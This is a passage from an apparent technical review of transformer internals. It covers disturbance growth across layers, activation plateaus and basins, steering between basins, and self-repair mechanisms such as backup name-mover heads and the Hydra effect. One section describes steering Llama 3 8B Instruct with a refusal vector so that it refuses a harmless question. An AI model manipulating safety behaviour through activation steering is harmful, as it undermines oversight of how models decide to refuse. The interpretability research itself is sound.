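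A value above zero means the disturbance that the layer stretches most grows faster than the stream. For the whole stack, Farid calculated Λ, the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent, without subtracting the stream's growth. The coherence κ is the logarithm of the whole stack's largest stretch divided by the sum of the logarithms of the individual layers' largest stretches. The results are averages over eight prompts.

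| Measure | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative exponent, average over layers | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Λ for the whole stack | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence κ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

In the smaller model, a typical trained layer stretches its most sensitive direction about ten times as much as it stretches the stream, compared with about twice before training. This ratio barely rises for the stack as a whole, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction. For example, if two layers each stretch the same direction tenfold and leave the rest unchanged, a disturbance along that direction grows a hundredfold. If they instead stretch directions at right angles, no disturbance grows more than tenfold, and κ is 0.5.

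Farid calls the total stretching moderate, but it is moderate only per layer. A Λ of 1.1 across 6 layers, or 0.58 across 12, means that the most sensitive disturbance grows very roughly a thousandfold over the full depth, so neither model is close to being a contraction in the strict sense.

Much of that growth only matches the growth of the stream itself, which Farid's figures allow us to estimate roughly. Dividing Λ by κ gives the average stretching per layer before any subtraction, about 3.1 in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger. Comparing those numbers with the relative exponents implies that the stream grows at a rate of about 0.8 and 0.5 per layer. Subtracting this growth from Λ leaves the most sensitive disturbance growing relative to the stream at a rate of only about 0.3 and 0.1 per layer, or roughly 35% and 10%. Disturbances in most other directions must grow more slowly, so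 many probably shrink as a share of the stream even while they grow in length.

The lack of alignment between layers also appears in larger models, but its origin is less clear. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 directions that each layer amplifies most with the 64 to which the next layer is most sensitive. In Llama, the overlap was no better than chance. In OLMo, it was at chance before training and rose to twice that level afterwards, whereas Farid found that alignment fell during training. The two studies differ in the number of directions they compare (one versus 64) and in their input (a 16-token context versus a single token), so their results may not conflict. Still, it is risky to assume that the Pythia pattern holds for training in general.

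### Which parts of a layer expand or contract

"Chaos in reason," by Jaca and colleagues, analyzes the parts of a layer separately. They worked mainly with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained for reasoning by distillation, and got similar results when they repeated the layer measurements on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

The MLP's largest singular value was above 1 at every layer, and on average the MLP amplified randomly oriented disturbances in all but the first few layers. Attention mixes the disturbed information from different tokens, but this step can't amplify a disturbance beyond what the block's fixed weight matrices allow, because the attention weights for each token add up to 1. A disturbance can also change the attention weights themselves, and Jaca and colleagues attribute the state-dependent amplification to this change. For attention as a whole, the largest singular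 value was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

Normalisation works the other way. For RMSNorm, leaving aside its learned scaling, the Jacobian is

J = (1/S) · (I − xxᵀ/|x|²)

where S is the root mean square of the stream's entries. The bracket deletes whatever part of the disturbance points along the stream, and the factor 1/S divides the rest. When S is above 1, this is a contraction. When S is below 1, the same formula enlarges the disturbance.

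Normalisation doesn't pull the stream itself back, because it acts only on the copy that the next block reads. Suppose S is 5 and a disturbance of length 1 lies at right angles to the stream. The MLP receives a disturbance of length 0.2. If it triples that, it adds a response of length 0.6 to the stream, where the original disturbance still has length 1. If the response is at right angles to the original disturbance, the total disturbance grows to about 1.17. It shrinks to 0.4 only if the response points in exactly the opposite direction. Normalisation limits the size of the response, but whether the disturbance shrinks depends on what the block has learned to write.

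To see how the parts work together, Jaca and colleagues added a tiny disturbance to the embedding of one token and tracked its size through the layers. It grew rapidly over the first few layers, levelled off through the middle and shrank over the last few. This shrinkage is consistent with Billa's finding about the end of Gemma-2-2B. Jaca and colleagues suggest that the model is finalizing its next-token prediction there. If so, the last layers may be discarding any information irrelevant to that prediction, whether or not it came from the disturbance, rather than restoring a normal state.

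On the middle plateau, the size of the disturbance was almost exactly proportional to its starting size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. Jaca and colleagues found no threshold below which the model removed the disturbance, apart from a floor set by numerical rounding.

The same tiny disturbances behave differently when followed across generated tokens. At first the disturbed and undisturbed runs produce identical text, and the distance between their activations may even shrink. Then one run produces a different token, which becomes part of the context for everything that follows, and the runs separate quickly. About 90% of pairs followed this pattern. Random sampling did not cause it, because the model always chose its most likely token.

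The outcome changed when the model could attend only a limited distance back. With a medium-sized window, the runs never separated. By the time the disturbed prompt slid out of the window, identical new tokens had filled it, so the model could no longer attend to the disturbance. With a window large enough to include the prompt, the runs still separated, but later. So a run can look stable for many tokens while a disturbance remains in its context, and the text can return to its undisturbed course without any correction by the layers.

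### When different prompts converge

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) make the boldest claim for contraction, proposing that a model's layers act as contractive maps and that each concept has its own attractor. They gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds, including Harry Potter and *The Lord of the Rings*. By layer 24, the prompts had formed a separate cluster for each world, although prompts about the same world shared few words. Similar clusters appeared for programming languages at layer 19 and for works of literature at layer 18.

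This evidence comes from comparing different prompts, without disturbing any of them. Bringing the activations for "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and a question about Mount Doom closer together is useful because both questions require knowledge of the same books. But the activations must also stay distinct enough for the model to answer each question. If the activations for the Gandalf prompt were disturbed and ended up elsewhere in the *Lord of the Rings* cluster, the model would not have recovered from the disturbance.

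Clusters can form without contraction. Suppose two streams of length 10 are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Suppose also that a layer adds the same vector of length 30 to each, at right angles to both, because both concern Tolkien. Their cosine similarity rises to 0.9, but the distance between them stays at 14.1, and a disturbance added to either stream would also keep its full length. Chytas and Singh use cosine similarity to pick the layer at which they locate each attractor, so high similarity at that layer would not by itself show contraction.

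Their mathematical model doesn't establish contraction either. They fit one simple map that, applied repeatedly, takes the prompts' starting states to their states at the chosen layer. They require the fitted map to be contractive, so it would be a contraction whatever the language model did. The choice of layer raises another difficulty. They estimate an attractor as the average state of a concept's prompts at the layer where the concepts are most distinct, so the concepts are no more distinct at any later layer. But states that had settled into an attractor should stay there.

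Chytas and Singh also show that their clusters are useful for steering. Subtracting the average state for toxic text at layer 16 lowered the toxicity score of Llama 2 7B's output from 71.6 to 37.7. The subtraction may have been large enough to move the residual stream into a different attractor basin, but its effect persisted through the later layers, so the experiment isn't evidence that those layers correct disturbances.

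In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a long description of an AI agent, seven paraphrases of it, and seven descriptions of other agents. With activations averaged over all the tokens, the paraphrases were much closer to one another than to the other descriptions, with average cosine distances of 0.0070 and 0.0221 at layer 24. At the last token alone, the difference vanished. At layer 8, for example, the distances were 0.234 and 0.238. The model predicts its next word from the last token's stream, so a pull on behaviour should show up there. Vasilenko therefore claims only that the paraphrases cluster, not that they are pulled to a point.

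### Why the results seem to disagree

Some of these studies seem to find stability and others near-chaos, but they measure different things.

| Study | What it compares | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025 | Moved and unmoved streams | Position in two directions | Better recovery from layers 7, 15 and 23 than from 0 and 31 |
| *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* | Streams with and without random noise | Size and direction of the difference | Growth from some layers, shrinkage from others |
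| Billa | Streams with and without random noise | Effect on the logits | Amplification between layers 18 and 24, then a sharp reduction |
| Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026 | All small disturbances | Relative sizes of the singular values | A few directions dominate |
| Farid | The most sensitive small disturbance | Length, and growth compared with the stream | Large growth in length, little compared with the stream |
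| Jaca and colleagues | Runs with and without a tiny random disturbance | Size at each layer | Growth, a plateau, then shrinkage |
| Chytas and Singh | Different prompts on one subject | Similarity of their streams | Clusters at particular layers |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers measure a disturbance's absolute size or its size relative to the residual stream. In the Pythia figures, a disturbance can grow roughly a thousandfold in length but only slightly faster than the stream itself. The angle between the disturbed and original streams would therefore stay nearly stable in the same run where the distance between them grows sharply. Dilution by the growing stream explains this difference, even if the model does nothing to correct the disturbance.

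Whether a disturbance grows or shrinks depends just as much on its direction. The largest singular value gives the growth in the worst-case direction, and random noise in a space of thousands of dimensions almost never points close to that direction. Random noise may also be a poor guide to steering vectors, because researchers choose steering vectors that the model uses. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by rotating the stream equally far towards candidate features and towards baselines such as random directions. Measuring a disturbance only along its original direction can also mislead. *Detecting the Disturbance* reports that this component decays after an injection, but it would also decay if later layers turned the disturbance towards other directions without shrinking it.

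The measurements rule out general contraction in the models studied, because a single direction in which disturbances grow is enough to disprove it, and the Pythia models have such directions at every layer. However, noise shrinks after entering some layers of LLaMA-2-7B, and the last layers of two small models reduce tiny disturbances in absolute size. Contraction in trained models therefore seems confined to certain layers and directions, with amplification elsewhere.

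The attractor proposal holds only if this contraction preserves the differences that matter, and the evidence so far doesn't establish that it does. Researchers have mostly measured random disturbances and differences between real prompts in separate experiments, using different models and metrics.

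## Are normal activations held in basins?

Some experiments compare random disturbances with differences between real prompts on the same scale. Researchers start from an activation that real text produced, move it step by step towards another point, and record how far it moves before the output changes. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, did this with the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. They took the stream at the last token of ten-token passages, just before the second layer, and rotated it in random directions without changing its length. They measured the effect on the model's predictions with the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

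The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, a flat stretch called an activation plateau. When Heimersheim and Mendel started instead from an artificial vector, drawn at random from a distribution with the same averages and correlations as real activations, the same kind of push had an immediate effect. So the robustness depends on where the stream starts, and real activations are unusually robust starting points. The difference between real and random vectors vanished when they intervened at the twelfth layer instead of the second, which suggests that the layers in between produce it, not the final conversion into probabilities. They also warned that the result might only mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly when its activations are unlike those it normally produces.

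Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real activations. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". With A and B for the streams at that word after the first layer, they replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

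and raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps. At first the final stream hardly moved. Somewhere near the middle it jumped to roughly where B would have put it, and then it hardly moved again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions.

Training creates these regions. In models with random weights, the final stream changed at a nearly steady rate along the whole path. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, the jump became sharper as the OLMo models trained, and was sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. The regions are also large, since a path between two prompts typically crossed one boundary while hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last MLP switched their gates on or off.

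Some pairs showed no jump. The final residual stream of a small Qwen model changed steadily between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", and Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both prompts lie in one region. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger Qwen models, perhaps because they make finer distinctions. Gemma did not fit the general pattern, although later work found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

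### Where the plateaus come from

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, repeated the interpolation in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large and recorded the stream at every layer after the intervention. At each layer they calculated

relative distance = |x − A| / (|x − A| + |x − B|)

where A and B are the streams of the two undisturbed runs at that layer and x is the stream of the interpolated run. The value is 0 at A and 1 at B. Each further layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them. What mattered most was the number of layers between the intervention and the recording, though early layers sharpened the curve somewhat more than late ones.

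To find which blocks cause the plateaus, they froze one kind at a time, fixing its output at the average over all the interpolation steps. Freezing the attention blocks made little difference, but freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus entirely. The MLPs' Jacobians were also largest at the boundary, so they respond weakly to changes near either prompt and strongly to changes halfway between them. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm gave almost identical curves, but it was originally trained with LayerNorm and lost it in later fine-tuning, so other parts may have learned to do the same job.

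Of the four accounts, a basin with an edge best fits the shape of these curves. Dilution would weaken a disturbance smoothly, without a sharp boundary. A fixed counterweight responds linearly, so it can't produce a boundary either. Recomputation works through attention, but the plateaus hardly changed when attention could not react. The steady proportionality that Jaca and colleagues found for tiny disturbances is compatible with a basin, because a plateau can be nearly flat and still have a slight slope.

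### Why crowded features need error correction

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because a theory predicted them. The theory starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which also motivates SAEs. Since the feature directions can't all be at right angles, a layer that reads one feature picks up a small false signal, called interference, whenever another is active.

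Interference between features adds up quickly. Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that around 100 features are active at once, out of roughly 20,000. If feature directions are random, two of them typically overlap by about 0.036 in 768 dimensions. If every active feature has strength 1, the contributions of 100 active features partly cancel but still leave a typical false reading of about 0.36 on an inactive feature, which should read 0. Among 20,000 features, more than 50 inactive ones would read above 1, as if they were fully active. Training could produce directions that interfere less than random ones, but some interference would remain, and each layer that computed with these readings would pass errors on to the next.

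A threshold reduces the problem. If a neuron outputs nothing until its reading passes some level, it drops small errors and passes on strong signals. *In search of natural features* (2026) compares this to a noise gate in audio equipment, which silences a channel until the sound is loud enough. The post adds that gating a random direction costs a model at least one bit of information in its weights. If a model cleans up a direction, then, training has spent capacity on it, which suggests that the direction matters to the model's computation. (The post also describes "attractors", but they are the end points of a mathematical search for the directions that an MLP cleans up most. Activations don't travel to them during a forward pass.)

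According to the theory, plateaus occur because a random push spreads thinly over thousands of features and stays below nearly every threshold, so later layers discard most of it. A push along a single feature should cross that feature's threshold at a much smaller size. Heimersheim and Mendel also tested this prediction, and found that GPT-2 reacted earlier to pushes towards other real activations than to random ones. Heimersheim later lost confidence in that comparison. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that directions which subtract the original activation change the output more, on average, than directions which don't, so the choice of baseline may account for much of the difference.

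Lawrence Chan, commenting on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, objected that plateaus don't require superposition. Many slightly different prompts call for the same answer but produce slightly different activations. A model that answers them all correctly must therefore be insensitive to small changes around real activations, and nothing in training requires the same insensitivity elsewhere. Heimersheim accepted that the results don't establish superposition, but replied that Chan had explained why a good model should have plateaus, not how its layers produce them. Both can be right, but Chan's argument is more general for the attractor proposal because it predicts robustness around normal activations whatever the features look like.

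### Testing which directions break a plateau

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim devised a sharper test. If each feature has its own threshold, a push split between two features should have to be larger than a push along either one. They took the stream a, at the last token of a five-token passage and usually at layer 2, and rotated it by an angle α:

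a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · |a| · d

Here d is a vector of length 1 at right angles to a. They continued the forward pass and measured the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed streams at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 passages. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest distance produced by the less disruptive direction. The angle therefore falls partway up the rise, after the plateau has ended.

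Next they mixed two directions, using cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂ for a range of mixing angles φ, and found the breaking angle for each mixture. Finally they fitted an exponent p to the results:

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

In this formula, α₁ and α₂ are the breaking angles for the two pure directions, and α is the breaking angle for the mixture. Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ removes any difference in how sensitive the model is to each direction alone. If p is 2, only the total size of the rescaled push matters, and a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction. The larger p is, the more the two directions behave as if they had separate thresholds. An even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure push to break the plateau. This factor is 1 for p = 2 and approaches 1.41 as p grows.

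Finding p = 2 would be a problem for the theory, because sensitivity to a direction d would then depend only on dᵀAd, with the same matrix A for every direction. A has at most as many independent eigenvectors as the residual stream has dimensions, so it can't make thousands of overlapping features each stand out from their mixtures.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared six kinds of direction in Gemma 2 9B. A contrastive direction is the difference between mean activations on matched prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender in "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for the directions that change later activations most. The strictest control averages the differences between randomly paired passages, so it resembles a contrastive direction except that it isn't based on a concept.

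| Direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| SAE latents, most active ones | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Differences of random pairs | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |

The contrastive result held in six models from different families, and across changes in the layer, the measure of the response, the threshold and the source of the text. As contrastive directions were rotated towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

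The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure push. The true effect may be stronger, because a difference of means only approximates whatever features the model uses. In a small artificial network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions, but 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest two other explanations for their results. Plateaus may reflect a learned robustness, perhaps broad basins of attraction, unrelated to cleaning up interference. Or real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full stream, and later layers may map small departures back onto it. Neither explanation would need fixed feature directions, and both are closer to the attractor proposal than the theory that inspired the experiment is. A high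 p also doesn't identify a feature, because when they searched for directions with the highest p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

The most important result for steering may be that contrastive directions break the plateau at smaller angles than random directions do. *Finding features in transformers* (2026), an earlier report from the same line of work, found that the angle was much smaller for a vector from English to Mandarin. In a small Qwen model, the vector's steering effect peaked at about 20 degrees, when roughly 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin. This kind of error correction protects the stream well against random noise but poorly against a good steering vector, so a wide plateau around random pushes doesn't imply that a model will resist steering.

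The results for SAE latents, which McKenzie and colleagues used for steering, are harder to interpret. In the earlier report, these latents broke the plateau no sooner than random directions, yet their p in the table above is greater than 2. The two results are compatible because p compares a direction with its own mixtures and does not measure the model's overall sensitivity to that direction. The experiments also chose their latents differently. Perhaps many SAE vectors must be added at high strength because they point only partly along a feature that the model uses.

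### Telling real activations from imitations

If real text puts the residual stream in special places, a vector that only resembles a real activation should behave differently from a real one. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built imitations by swapping each active SAE latent in a real activation for another that is active about as often. In a more careful version, they also preserved the angles between the strongest latent and the others. When they pushed real activations towards these careful imitations, the model reacted almost as it did to pushes towards real activations. But the imitations had weaker plateaus around them than real activations did, so matching these properties was not enough to put a vector in one of the robust places.

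Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, make the most developed case that real activations sit in basins. The team, based mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Their main tool is a circle. Starting from an activation x, they choose a direction u of length 1 at right angles to it and trace

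γ(θ) = |x| · (cos θ · x/|x| + sin θ · u)

The circle γ(θ) is at x when θ = 0 and at −x when θ = 180 degrees. Every point has the same length, so any differences come from direction alone. They then pass every point through one or more layers, f, and examine the resulting loop, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). For many of these probes, they remove all the text before the token except the marker that begins every input.

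They first measured norm growth, the length of the stream after the layers divided by its length before. Most middle layers lengthened the stream modestly near a real activation and much more further round the circle. At several layers, norm growth also had a small local peak at the real activation, within the low-growth region.

They compared this pattern with three kinds of synthetic activation. The crudest, random directions with realistic lengths, fell outside the low-growth region. The others were shuffled activations, which mix coordinates from different real activations, and Gaussian activations, which match the averages and correlations of real ones. Both fell inside the low-growth region but missed the small peak, and at many layers they got shorter.

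That shrinkage is very unlikely to happen by chance, because the stream grows by default and a layer can shorten it only by writing substantially against what is already there.

Finlayson and colleagues found that norm growth alone separated real activations from synthetic Gaussian ones well at the best layer of each model. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that the norm of a randomly chosen real activation grows more than that of a randomly chosen synthetic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC at the best layer was 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo, but it fell close to chance by the last layers of Llama and Qwen.

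The second quantity was speed, the length of dη/dθ, which measures how far the output moves for a small turn of the input. Speed was low around real activations and peaked near 90 degrees on either side. Over a single layer, however, it was just as low around the better synthetic activations. Real and synthetic activations differed when Finlayson and colleagues drew the circle through two activations at once and used several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 of Llama. Each real activation was then in a separate low-speed region, with a high-speed barrier between the two, while two synthetic activations generally shared one region. On 128 new pairs of each kind, the height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model and the type of synthetic activation.

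This extends the work on stable regions by suggesting that the boundaries exist specifically between activations that text produces. A vector that has realistic averages and correlations but was not produced by text has no region of its own.

Finlayson and colleagues also inserted sets of 128 synthetic activations at various layers of Llama and recorded their norm growth at each later layer. The growth gradually approached that of real activations. Random directions moved into the low-growth region almost immediately, and shuffled activations eventually reached a small peak like the one where real activations sit. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the layers route unnatural activations into more natural parts of the space.

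Dilution could explain some of this, because the stream could look more natural even if the synthetic part were all still there. The shortening at many layers is evidence of some active removal too, but we can't tell from norm growth how much of the synthetic vector remains.

### Steering from one basin to another

On the basin account, weak steering fails because later layers return the residual stream to its original basin, and stronger steering works because it pushes the stream into a different one. Without an independent way to locate the basins, this account could explain any outcome after the fact. Finlayson and colleagues therefore mapped the basins first and then steered into them.

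Their first test used Llama 3 8B Instruct and a refusal vector, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. While the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", the stream at each token sat in a low-expansion basin, and many tokens had a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. When the model refused a request about poisoning someone, the arrangement was reversed. Finlayson and colleagues then pushed the stream into the refusal basin at only the first token of the answer about the sky. The model refused, and the stream at most later tokens also fell in the refusal basin.

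Researchers usually add a refusal vector at every token, so it is striking that a push at one token was enough. But the demonstration covers one harmless request, and the push was stronger than usual. A push of the same strength that stopped outside the basin would have been a useful comparison. The refusal's persistence across later tokens also doesn't show that the layers kept the stream in place, because once an answer has begun as a refusal, the text so far and the activations at the first token both make the model more likely to continue it.

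In the second test, Finlayson and colleagues computed the average layer-16 activation of Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between these averages as steering vectors. Maps along these directions showed one basin per language, and the English basin was by far the largest. As they rotated English activations towards Chinese, the model's next token switched from English to Chinese at about the point where the residual stream moved from the English basin to the Chinese one.

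If steering moves the stream between basins, a fixed strength should be too weak for some tokens and too strong for others. So they chose the strength separately for each token, placing the stream at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. For comparison, they tuned a single fixed strength on 1,000 Wikipedia tokens. They also calculated an upper limit, called an oracle, by picking the strength that worked best for each token after seeing the results. They tested on 10,000 English tokens from Wikipedia and another 10,000 from FineWeb, a collection of web pages not used in the tuning. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese and how often it wasn't. Punctuation and other neutral tokens are in neither group.

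| How they chose the strength | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, FineWeb | Chinese, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.16% | 18.74% | 58.61% |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.18% | 8.18% | 74.81% |
| By basin | 10.55% | 6.61% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 3.92% | 82.36% |

On FineWeb, choosing the strength by basin cut failures by a fifth, from 8.18% to 6.61%, and closed a little over a third of the gap to the oracle. On Wikipedia, where the fixed strength had been tuned, it closed only about a tenth of the gap. All improvements were statistically significant. Even the oracle failed on some tokens, mainly those partway through an English word, because no strength made the model switch there.

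This is better evidence than the refusal example, because the maps led to a prediction that could have failed. It shows that the geometry contains useful information about how strongly to steer, but not that the basins cause the behaviour. Any sensible rule that adapts the strength to each token might beat a fixed strength, and the only other such rule in the comparison is the oracle. The speed minimum may also just mark where the output has stopped changing quickly, which would make it a good target whether or not anything pulls the stream there.

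### Do the basins attract?

Disturbances can grow even in a low-speed region. Suppose the path between two real streams, A and B, is 10 units long. A few layers stretch the 4 units at each end by a factor of 1.2 and the middle 2 units by a factor of 3, making the path 15.6 units long. A disturbed stream that was 2 units from A along the path is now 2.4 units away, but its distance as a share of the whole path has fallen from 20% to about 15%.

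Shinkle and Heimersheim's relative distance would register this as movement towards A, and a map of speed would show a basin around A, even though nothing has returned to A and all the distances have grown. Finlayson and colleagues say they are mainly interested in relative expansion, and they call a region compressed when it expands less than its surroundings. For there to be an attractor, distances must shrink in absolute terms, and Finlayson and colleagues' circles could show whether this happens. The input moves along the circle at |x| per radian, so distances along it shrink only if the output moves at less than |x| per radian.

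Relative expansion still matters for behaviour. If differences between prompts grow much faster than a small disturbance, the disturbance ends up too small to change the answer. This could make a model robust without removing the disturbance, much as dilution makes an old vector less important in a growing stream. Unlike dilution, relative expansion depends on where the stream is and is strongest at the boundaries between regions.

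Removing the context leaves the model almost nothing from which to recompute lost information, so whatever the probes detect must come mostly from the MLPs. But it also makes it uncertain whether the same basins hold activations in ordinary use, when attention keeps bringing in information from earlier, undisturbed tokens. That information might move the stream out of a basin or help to keep it there. Finlayson and colleagues repeated the norm-growth measurements with the full text in place and found similar patterns, but the curves that link basins to English or Chinese output come from tokens without their context.

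The most serious gap for the attractor proposal is between reaching a normal region and returning to the original state. A synthetic activation has no original state, since no text produced it, so its drift towards natural norm growth can't show a return. A disturbed real activation has an original state, but if the push crosses a barrier, later layers could help keep the stream in a region that belongs to a different prompt, which is the effect the steering experiments depend on.

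A stream can also move to a new region and keep some of its old content. *There are walls in language models*, an informal study of Gemma 3 27B, found separate clusters for factual answers and creative stories. Injecting activations to force the model across the gap made it switch abruptly between the two types of response, but some responses mixed them, such as one with a lighthouse keeper named Paris. The study describes its clusters as "geometric launchpads, not dynamical attractors".

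Experiments that disturb a real activation and compare it with its own undisturbed run come closer to testing whether it returns. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) disrupted a small set of directions closely tied to the next-token prediction, turning that part of the stream by about 100 degrees in each of ten models. Later layers repaired only part of the change. On a varied set of prompts, the remaining deviation reached about 30 degrees in GPT-OSS 120B, a large open model from OpenAI. So the stream moved a long way back towards its own undisturbed direction, which a basin shared by many prompts would not by itself explain. We can't tell from an angle whether later layers cancelled the false content or outweighed it by recomputing the correct content from the intact prompt.

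## How much of an ablation does a model undo, and which parts do it?

Researchers can trace a recovery to its source more easily with a logit than with an angle, because a logit is a sum of contributions, one from each component. They can delete an attention head, measure how far the correct answer's logit falls, and check which later components' contributions have changed. Researchers found most of the known repair mechanisms early on, between 2022 and 2024, when they were studying small models. A more exact analysis from 2026 found that how much each mechanism contributes varies greatly between models.

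### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so they called the task indirect object identification. A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and giving the other. They scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

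They traced most of this behavior to 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, and others use this to turn attention away from it. Three "name mover" heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. Two "negative" heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower those names' logits.

To make sure they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the information that a name comes next but removes the information about which name it is. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now raised the right name's logit, and Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential ones backup name movers.

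The backups behaved differently from one another in the intact model. Four acted much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one preferred the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subject of each clause. But the model depends on them once the name movers are gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

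### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair.

The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer and each MLP, they replaced its output at the last token with its output on 15 other prompts, one at a time. They then compared the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its total effect, which is how much that logit changes when later layers can react to the replacement.

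At most layers and on most prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. It ought to be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of input they might use. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which had lowered the top answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

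McGrath and colleagues separate these two responses with a toy model:

y = x(u) + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, x is an early component that simply passes it on, so x(u) = u, and f is a later component that can react to both. Suppose a researcher sets x to zero and finds that the output y doesn't change. Two different rules for f would produce this result. Under erasure, f = −x, so f always cancels x. Under true repair, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and otherwise f supplies u itself. With u = 2, the numbers are:

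| Rule for f | Intact model | After x is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| True repair | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

In both rows, f rises by 2 when x disappears. The change in later components therefore doesn't show whether they took over x's role or stopped cancelling x. To distinguish the two, a study also has to report what those components did in the intact model.

After an ablation in Chinchilla, some later components take over the lost function and others stop erasing, in proportions that depend on the ablated layer's depth. McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effect they removed with the total change in all later layers' direct effects. For ablations in the middle layers, where the two were most closely related, later layers made up about 70% of the loss. The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. After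 ablations in early layers, most of the response came from attention. By layer 23, almost all of it came from MLPs that had stopped erasing, so there was hardly any takeover where compensation was most regular.

### Why removing a suppressed signal looks like help

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what head 10.7, one of the negative heads in GPT-2 Small, does. Given "All's fair in love and", the early layers predict "love" again, because words that have appeared once often reappear. Head 10.7 detects this prediction in the residual stream, attends to the earlier "love", and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

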